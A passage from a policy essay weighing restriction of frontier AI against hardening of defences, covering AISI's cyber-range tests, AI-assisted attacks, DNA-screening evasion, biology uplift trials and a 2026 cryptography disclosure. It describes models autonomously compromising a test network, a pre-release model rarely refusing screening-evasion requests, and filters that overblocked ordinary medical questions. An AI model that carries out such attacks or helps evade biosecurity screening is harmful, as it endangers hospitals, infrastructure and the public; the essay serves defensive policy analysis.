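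The table suggests that good protection stopped the best models of early summer but not those of late autumn. It cannot show which defences mattered, because the networks also differ in size, layout and the attacker's goal. A better experiment would run one model against the same network many times, with one defence on in some runs and off in others.

Zero Energy, a test network that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps, is the most informative case. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate account systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build. AISI's chief executive had expected it to withstand attacks for much longer than it did.

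Each model started on a machine that could connect to the network but had no login details. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the researchers' Windows systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

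GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, both about 60% lower. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the true success rate.

The network was weaker than its designers intended. An error in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test therefore leaves open whether the models can get past working segmentation. The error also shows how easily segmentation can fail, since specialists built this network and Britain's NCSC helped to review its security. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches issued since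 September.

A security team watching the network might have stopped some of the attacks. If the team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out, a 42.6-hour attack would finish 11% of the time and a 15.4-hour attack 45% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack, which took 5.3 hours, would finish 76% of the time. Monitoring would therefore stop fewer attacks as attackers get faster, even if they are no better at hiding.

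There is also reason to expect defenders to do worse than AISI's findings suggest. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI calling them "a floor, not a ceiling". For example, a model working with a skilled human might do better than one working alone.

After the test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few hospitals could patch their scanners that quickly. Removing an unneeded login page from the internet is easier and also protects against undiscovered flaws in that page.

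### Real attacks and defensive trials

Outside the laboratory, attackers have mostly used simpler methods. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combined free hacking frameworks, originally made for authorised testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

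The NCSC found that these attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. Their tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people do, but they were also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. The agency thinks standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen.

This is the best evidence that ordinary defences work against AI-assisted attackers, but it covers only the attacks that organisations noticed and reported, and noisy attacks are the easiest to notice. It is also weak evidence about models that can do original security research, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. Most attackers do not yet have such a model without its safeguards.

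In the summer, advanced models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they used basic means such as exposed login details, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A hospital that stores passwords safely and requires a second proof of identity would block some of these routes.

*OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Sabin, 2026) mentions an attack on US water systems that used code apparently written by AI. Attackers used to need a long time to understand the equipment in such systems, and AI shortens that preparation.

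Defenders have begun to use the same models. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. In the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre describes similar work to find out how departments can use frontier models safely. These trials show that AI can find the kind of mistakes that red teams exploit. But AISI had security specialists to judge the findings and engineers to make the repairs, and small hospitals usually lack such staff.

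Letting AI respond to attacks by itself is riskier. Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Mistakes by an AI can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers, who can try again elsewhere. For example, a hospital's AI may interrupt a patient's treatment by wrongly disconnecting a machine.

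### The August 2026 letter

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter about AI-assisted attacks. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window* (2026) reports their warning that the time left to strengthen defences was short. Axios put it at months. The letter made requests of four groups:

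- Every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses and set higher security standards for what it buys and builds, including code written by AI.
- Security and technology companies should make AI defences that infrastructure operators can actually use, and share what they learn about attackers.
- Governments should pay for cyber defence, coordinate it from the local to the international level, and pass on useful intelligence.
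- Frontier AI companies should give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money, training and practical help.

Sabin points out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Many also sell AI or security products, so they gain if others spend more on defence. That does not make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to ask what the signatories themselves have paid for.

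Anthropic and OpenAI have since given vetted defenders access to more capable models, but this does not give hospitals and water companies the staff or money they lack. The first request has probably had limited effect so far, since the NCSC was still seeing attackers succeed through familiar weaknesses three months later.

### Public programmes and legal duties

Governments already help some operators directly. Idaho National Laboratory searches the networks of American energy companies for intruders on behalf of the Department of Energy. INL (2026) describes visits to companies that have received federal grants to strengthen the power grid, and includes advice for the rest of the sector based on the findings. CISA runs red-team tests like those described above. In Britain, the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme helps organisations protect themselves against common attacks, and the Government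 Cyber Action Plan is meant to improve security across the public sector.

Ji and Lohn say the US government has cut CISA's resources and moved some of its powers elsewhere, leaving AI companies to fill the gap. They think these companies can help find and patch flaws but have little reason to protect the whole country. They want the government to measure how exposed the country is, test how systems perform under attack and shorten recovery times.

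Some operators also have a legal duty to protect their systems and data. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 require operators of essential services, including power, water and healthcare, to take proportionate security measures. In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to back up patient data and plan for its recovery. American water companies have resisted similar rules. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and industry groups sued.

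Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cyber security services to the US government, calls in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) for a binding deadline by which critical infrastructure must be ready for AI attackers. A deadline would force managers to act, but a hospital without extra money might have to cut care to meet it.

### Thousands of organisations or a few

The main objection to relying on hardening is that thousands of hospitals, utilities, schools and councils have to do the work, and many will do it late or badly. By contrast, a government can restrict a closed model by dealing with one company, as the US government did in June.

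Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour hardening, accept much of this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they explain why governments underinvest in hardening. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and somebody to warn local organisations and help them respond. They think the US government is bad at such tasks because too many people can block a decision and procedures have multiplied. Restricting an AI company is easier, since the president can do it alone. It can also feel fairer, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

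They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with other technologies. This is a sensible long-term aim, but it would do little to protect a hospital that may face much stronger attackers next year.

Hardening helps an organisation even if others do not take part. A hospital with good backups recovers faster from an attack whatever other hospitals do, while one developer's restrictions on a model lose most of their value once another developer publishes a comparable one. However, if only some hospitals harden their systems, criminals may move on to those that have done nothing.

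A few suppliers can also protect many organisations at once. If 1,000 hospitals buy their patient-record systems from five suppliers, those five can make multi-factor login the default for all 1,000. Kapoor and Narayanan give a precedent from the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Part of the remedy was for software makers to improve browsers and operating systems that millions of people used. Secure defaults work less well for old equipment, which may never receive the update.

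Shared services could help with the shortage of staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and illness. Few small hospitals can afford that, but a regional team could watch dozens of them. But the team would need access to all the hospitals' networks, so an attacker who broke into the team's systems could reach every hospital at once.

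An organisation that can afford a defence may still lose money by buying it, because others bear part of the harm from an attack. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $3 million and cost patients and neighbouring hospitals another $4 million. A defence that halves the chance costs $200,000 a year. It would save the hospital an expected $150,000 a year (5% of $3 million), which is less than the defence costs. It would save everyone together an expected $350,000 (5% of $7 million), so society would be better off if the hospital bought it.

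Vendor liability would make software vendors pay some of the cost when flaws in their products cause harm. That would give them a reason to ship safer products, but courts would have to distinguish harm caused by a vendor's mistake from harm caused by a hospital's failure to install a patch. Vendors might also raise prices or stop supporting old equipment sooner.

Insurers can encourage hospitals to keep offline backups by charging more, or refusing cover, if they have none. This works while attacks hit only a few customers at a time. If one AI-assisted campaign hit hundreds at once, an insurer might be unable to pay all the claims, so insurers may exclude such events or charge more to cover them than a small hospital can afford.

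A public grant is more direct. In the example, a grant of just over $50,000 a year would make the defence worthwhile for the hospital and save other people an expected $200,000.

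## Defences against AI-assisted biological attack

A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, but developing and delivering a defence against a new contagious pathogen takes months. Scientists have to identify the pathogen, then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. Meanwhile, the pathogen can keep spreading from person to person after a single release.

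A biological attacker's job is harder than a hacker's. A hacker can work from a desk and may need only one flaw in a system, while someone making a biological weapon has to complete a series of physical steps, and other people can intervene at each one.

| Step | What makes it hard | How others can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | It takes expert judgement to tell a workable plan from an unworkable one | AI developers refuse requests and report suspicious users |
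| Getting materials | Suppliers may ask who the customer is and why they want the material | Suppliers screen orders, and governments control some materials |
| Laboratory work | It takes equipment, time and practical skill | Laboratories vet staff, and colleagues report suspicious work |
| Production and release | Larger quantities are harder to make and handle, and may harm the attacker | Police and intelligence agencies investigate |
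| Spread | The attacker no longer has to do anything | Early detection, masks, clean air and vaccines limit the harm |

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four steps. The chance of completing all four is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If screening cuts the chance of getting the materials to 5%, the overall chance falls to 0.6%. If AI instead raises the chance at every step to 70%, the overall chance rises to 24%. Modest help at each step can therefore greatly increase the risk. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, although a group with the skill for one step probably has some skill for the others.

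### The Active Site trial

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in summer 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the only virus used was harmless. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

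The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

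The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people finished. They had expected completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the internet group's actual rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

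The trial estimated that people with models were 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks. If a 1.4-fold gain had applied independently to each task, they would have been 2.7 times as likely, so this trial gives little sign that gains multiply from one step to the next.

The trial was in some ways easier than mounting an attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they worked only 20 hours a week, could not study the tasks at home, and had to stop after eight weeks.

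### Why newer models may help more

Many people took the result as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that bad advice was also to blame. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection. A model should be able to help with this choice because it involves no laboratory work.

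The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right pieces, but many of them requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% based on the original count. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group.

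Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a repeat of the trial, but nobody can say how much larger without running one.

Models help far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so people who learn to use them well may benefit more.

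Laboratory robots could reduce the need for practical skill. In an experiment in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote the instructions for a robot to assemble DNA, and the robot succeeded in all three trials once the model had corrected errors in its code. This was one routine procedure in a laboratory that already had the robot. Planning a whole project is still difficult for models. GPT-6 Astra produced a correct plan for only 27% of the tasks in *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) that required a complete laboratory procedure, and after ten attempts at each it had not solved 14 of 50. The failures rarely came from a lack of basic knowledge. An experienced biologist would have caught most of the errors in a routine check, but a novice might not have.

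SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had not expected. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so inexperience still stopped most people in the time they had.

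### Developers' assessments of current models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold because it could not confidently rule this out. It concluded that the model had not reached the second. In June, it had found that judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could already significantly help well-resourced attackers.

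Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of related fields. None rated it as highly as a world-leading expert. It produced over-optimistic plans, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew the subject caught these errors more often than those who did not, so a trained biologist may get more dangerous help from the model than a novice.

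Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise to test whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second threshold either. No plan from its latest exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the company assessment quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in that model's biological abilities.

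Real cases have involved experts as well. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research and Anthropic blocked them. The Active Site trial provides little evidence about such people.

Even a large uplift in the laboratory might raise the overall risk by a much smaller factor. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). This forecast is an informed guess, but it fits the view that an attacker who gets past one obstacle still faces others.

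### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Staff can then check any match and the customer who ordered it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen orders this way. Other suppliers may not, and screening can fail. In a 2023 controlled test by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped pieces of a dangerous virus's genetic material.

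AI can make screening harder by designing proteins that may do the same job as a known harmful protein but have quite different sequences. In an October 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, then ran them through four screening programs. One program missed more than three-quarters of them. The researchers then worked with the programs' makers on a fix, and afterwards the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to still work.

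The 97% figure does not cover all the altered versions. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which proteins would work, without making any of them, so some sequences that screening missed may be harmless and some predicted to fail may be dangerous. The repair does not help at a company that does not install it or does not screen at all. Buyers could also avoid the check by using machines that produce DNA in their own laboratories, unless the makers of those machines build in screening.

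General-purpose models have some ability to get round screening too. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design genetic material for ten pathogens that would pass screening and still work. The model met all the criteria for one pathogen, though Anthropic doubts that the automatic grading reliably shows what would work in a laboratory. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused such requests. OpenAI corrected this before release, and the versions with full safeguards refused them all.

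The legal duty to screen is weaker than the technology:

- **United States.** A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. A bill introduced in the Senate in early 2026 would make screening compulsory for suppliers. In September, Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American rules.
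- **European Union.** The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The proposal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.
- **United Kingdom.** Guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers to screen orders and customers, but following it is voluntary.

When only some suppliers take part, a customer refused by one can try another, just as a user refused by one AI developer can. A law covering every supplier in a large market would help, especially if foreign companies had to comply to sell there.

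### Slowing an outbreak

If an attack succeeds, the damage depends on how soon people notice it and how easily the pathogen spreads. Many of these defences work equally well against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon.

| Defence | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Hospital reporting, tests of wastewater for known pathogens, samples from some air travellers | A permanent network that reads all the genetic material in samples and can spot an unknown pathogen |
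| Protective equipment | Disposable respirators, and reusable ones that last much longer | Enough good respirators in storage for all essential workers |
| Cleaner indoor air | Ventilation, filters, ultraviolet lamps, and a voluntary American standard from 2023 | Legal standards for public buildings, and wide use of far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light meant to be safe around people |
| Rapid vaccines | mRNA vaccines, which makers can redesign quickly for a new pathogen | Vaccines ready within 100 days, with factories prepared to make them |

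Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner catches it at one-eighth the size. But a warning helps only if officials trust it and act. That is hard when the first sign is an unfamiliar genetic sequence in a wastewater sample and nobody is obviously ill.

Masks and clean air can work before anyone has identified the pathogen, provided that it spreads through the air. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. If masks prevent 40% of infections, the number falls to 1.5 and the outbreak still grows, though more slowly. If cleaner air then prevents 40% of the remaining infections, the number is

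2.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9

With both measures, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would achieve this alone, but slowing the growth still helps. A single case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection if each person infects 1.5 others, compared with about 9,500 if each infects 2.5.

People can put on a respirator within minutes if they already have one, but fitting better ventilation in thousands of schools and offices takes years. Governments therefore have to pay for most of this protection before they know whether they will need it.

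Vaccines are the last defence to arrive, even when development goes well. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer in an American trial received a vaccine 66 days later. Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by full trial results in December, almost 11 months after the sequence appeared. Most of that time went on testing and production, which AI speeds up less than it does design. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, is trying to cut the total to 100 days. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

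### Restrictions specific to biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering by removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models lost little general ability, and they remained poor at the filtered subject even after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had been less resistant to such training.

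This makes filtering one of the few restrictions that can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights. However, the filtered models could use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing information from ordinary biology. Other developers also have no duty to filter their data.

Developers can also filter the training data of specialised models that learn from genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, one such open model, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability by training the public model further. An attacker would need data and some expertise to do the same, so the omission probably hinders novices more than specialists.

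Developers of closed models can vet users instead. Biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its life-science model. Biologists are easier to vet than individual security researchers, because most biologists who need such a model work at an institution that can vouch for them. Vetting by credentials alone would not have excluded the scientists in Anthropic's five cases, so developers still have to monitor what approved users do.

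These controls also burden ordinary users. Fable 5's filters often interfered with everyday questions about symptoms and test results. In August, Anthropic changed them so that they passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can avoid most of these controls, and one such model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the biology tasks in SaferAI's comparison. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) proposes taxing developers according to how much their models add to the risk. The tax would reward safer designs, but setting it would require pricing a risk that experts struggle to measure.

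An open-weight model cannot supply the materials for a biological attack. A DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used, and the protection from masks and air filters does not depend on the attacker's tools.

### Comparing biology with cybersecurity

The case for restriction is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, mainly because a biological attack could do much more harm and take much longer to recover from. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware, but deaths that occur before a vaccine arrives can't be reversed.

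Restriction also hinders defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Filters on hacking get in the way of security teams, but most of the work of detecting outbreaks, cleaning air and making respirators needs no help with dangerous pathogens. Vaccine and gene-therapy researchers need some of the restricted abilities, but they are a smaller group and easier to vet. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference. All its enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security to search their code for flaws, but only vetted organisations can use the model for the riskier kinds of biology.

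The evidence of danger is weaker, however, because it consists of tests, expert ratings and a few suspicious conversations instead of real attacks. Someone who wants proof of harm before accepting restrictions will find much more of it in cybersecurity, but waiting for the same proof in biology could mean waiting for an outbreak.

The value of restriction also depends on how many people would attempt an attack. In the earlier example of the vulnerable world hypothesis, reducing the number of groups from 100 to 50 hardly lowered the chance of a catastrophe. If only two groups would try, each with a 5% chance of success, stopping one of them cuts the risk from almost 10% to 5%. Biological attacks have been rare, which suggests that few people would attempt one, but that number could grow if AI made attacks seem easier.

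Restriction would help least against states, because they have their own scientists and laboratories. A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that other countries have to rely mostly on deterring them.

The case is therefore strongest for narrow measures aimed at individuals and small groups: compulsory DNA screening, filtered training data, and vetting of users who want access to the riskiest biological capabilities. It is weaker for withholding whole models because of their biological knowledge, since that would deprive many researchers of a useful tool and would stop working once an open-weight model matched them.

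## Whether restriction buys enough time for hardening

Restriction can delay attackers, but the delay protects people only if defenders do enough hardening before it ends. That depends on when they start, how fast they work and whether a good defence exists.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a specific dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. It can therefore be longer than the capability lag, which starts only when a closed model has the capability. Suppose researchers can see in January that models will soon be able to attack a common type of hospital scanner. A closed model can do it in June, and an open-weight model can do it in December. The lag is six months, but hospitals have eleven months to prepare.

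Better forecasting starts the buffer sooner, which is why Toner welcomes developers' uplift trials. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in 2025, it reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already started and that work on defences should begin.

Limited restriction extends the buffer. Toner supports keeping new frontier models closed while comparable open-weight models are months or years away, and she does not mind if people call this nonproliferation.

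For cyber security, she suggests using the time to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in the field. Many of the measures don't need AI, and her suggestions for biology are mostly ordinary pandemic defences.

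### Giving defenders a capability first

Differential access means letting defenders use a capability before attackers can. Project Glasswing did this for the makers of important software. AISI similarly describes the capability lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the most capable closed models. Defenders without access have the same months to prepare, but must do so without those models.

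Toner wants defensive products that improve as models do. Differential access works best when defenders can do most of the work of finding and fixing flaws on a computer, as Mozilla did with Firefox. A hospital with the same model might find a flaw in its scanner within an hour, but it would still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

### A simple timing model

Suppose that defenders fix half of the exposed systems every h months. After t months, the share still exposed is

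2^(−t/h)

If h is 3, half the systems are still exposed after three months and a quarter after six. The table shows the share still exposed when attackers get the capability. The figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that every system is exposed at first and that repairs begin when the capability appears in a closed model.

| Time to fix half of the exposed systems | Six-month lag | Nine-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
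|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 13% | 6% |
| 6 months | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 12 months | 71% | 59% | 50% |
| 36 months | 89% | 84% | 79% |

A six-month lag is within the range AISI measured for hacking. Organisations that take a year to fix half their systems would still have 71% exposed when that lag ended. Three more months of delay would cut this to 59%, while fixing systems twice as fast would cut it to 50% without restricting anyone. To reach 25% through delay alone, a government would have to extend the lag to two years, more than three times recent estimates.

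Extra delay helps most when defenders repair systems at a moderate pace. If h is about five months, three more months reduce the exposed share by 15 percentage points. If h is three years, they reduce it by only 5 points, because defenders repair few systems in that time. If h is one month, fewer than 2% of systems are still exposed after six months, so more delay can reduce the share very little.

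Starting early gives defenders as much extra time as lengthening the delay by the same amount. Defenders who act on a forecast three months before the capability appears have nine months to harden systems instead of six. If the share of exposed systems halves with every three months of work (h = 3) and defenders do nothing for the first four months, 63% of systems are still exposed after six months, instead of 25%.

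The model assumes a fixed list of repairs, but researchers keep finding new flaws, which expose repaired systems again. If new flaws exposed 5% of the repaired systems each month and h were 12, the exposed share would settle at just under half, no matter how long the delay lasted.

The model also leaves out how attackers choose their targets. Suppose there are 1,000 hospitals, h is 12, and a gang can attack 200 of them in a year. If it picks hospitals at random, extending the lag from six months to nine cuts its successes from about 141 to 119. If it first scans for exposed hospitals, it can find 200 after either lag. The longer lag still postpones the attacks by three months, but the extra repairs do not reduce the number that succeed.

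A government may not know how quickly its hospitals and utilities patch their software. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose ways to measure how well a country could cope with AI-assisted attacks, including how quickly organisations adopt patches. When they tried the framework on Australia using public data, they found a detailed index for health emergencies but no equally useful one for cyber security. Without figures on patching speed, officials cannot tell whether a six-month delay gives organisations enough time.

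### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that both had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. To give defenders time, they restricted access to the findings, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also moved up their own switch to newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

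When a browser connects to a bank, it uses public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key with the bank's server, even though others may be listening, and to check a digital signature that proves the server belongs to the bank. Both steps rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the main older systems, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, while elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem.

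A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so cryptographers spent years preparing replacements based on other mathematics. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST published the first post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found do not affect these standards.

Delay is unusually valuable here because the replacement was ready before the threat appeared, so every month of secrecy lets more systems switch to it. Without a replacement, delay would mostly postpone the harm. Defenders also do not need to know the details of the attack. A bank can move to ML-KEM without learning how the old algorithm fails, whereas Mozilla cannot repair a flaw in Firefox without knowing where it is.

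### Rediscovery sets the deadline

The weaknesses have always existed, so anyone with a good enough model and enough skill may find them. Two companies found them separately, which suggests that finding them did not take extraordinary luck. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

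Even a vague warning can help others search for the same attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the first guesses. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda thought that widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the official warning mentioned no breakthrough in quantum computing. Valsorda could be wrong, but such guesses narrow the search.

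Nobody knows how long rediscovery will take. The lag of four to seven months that AISI reports is for hacking and may not apply to advanced mathematics. Still, if open-weight models reach today's closed frontier in 2027, as Britain's NCSC expects, many more people will be able to look for the weaknesses. A hostile state with its own frontier model could find them earlier and tell nobody, so defenders might not know they had run out of time to fix them.

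It may already be too late to protect some secrets. The US National Security Agency (NSA) states, in the warning that Tsai quotes, that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Suppose a diplomat sends a message today that must stay secret for ten years. Her ministry switches to the new standards next year, and three years from now a rival that recorded the message learns how to break the old encryption. The switch protects her later messages, but the rival can read the first one seven years too soon.

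### Why migration is slow

Payment terminals, cars, industrial controllers and office software all contain cryptography, and an organisation may have no complete list of which of its systems use it. Both ends of a connection have to support a new standard before the connection can use it. The new signatures are also much larger, which is a problem for devices with little memory or slow connections. Even the smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Some old equipment cannot take the update.

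Rushing the hardening may cause outages. Inquisitr's *Anthropic bars Claude from research to break encryption* (2026), citing CBS News, reports that patches for cryptographic weaknesses disrupted banks and government agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The public explanations for November's outages don't fully support that account, since the FAA's failure followed work on its cables. Still, a mistake in a bank's cryptography can lock out its customers.

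### The American and British responses

On December 2, the NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of the most sensitive US government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. They already faced a January 1 deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's set of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA and two other agencies also said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

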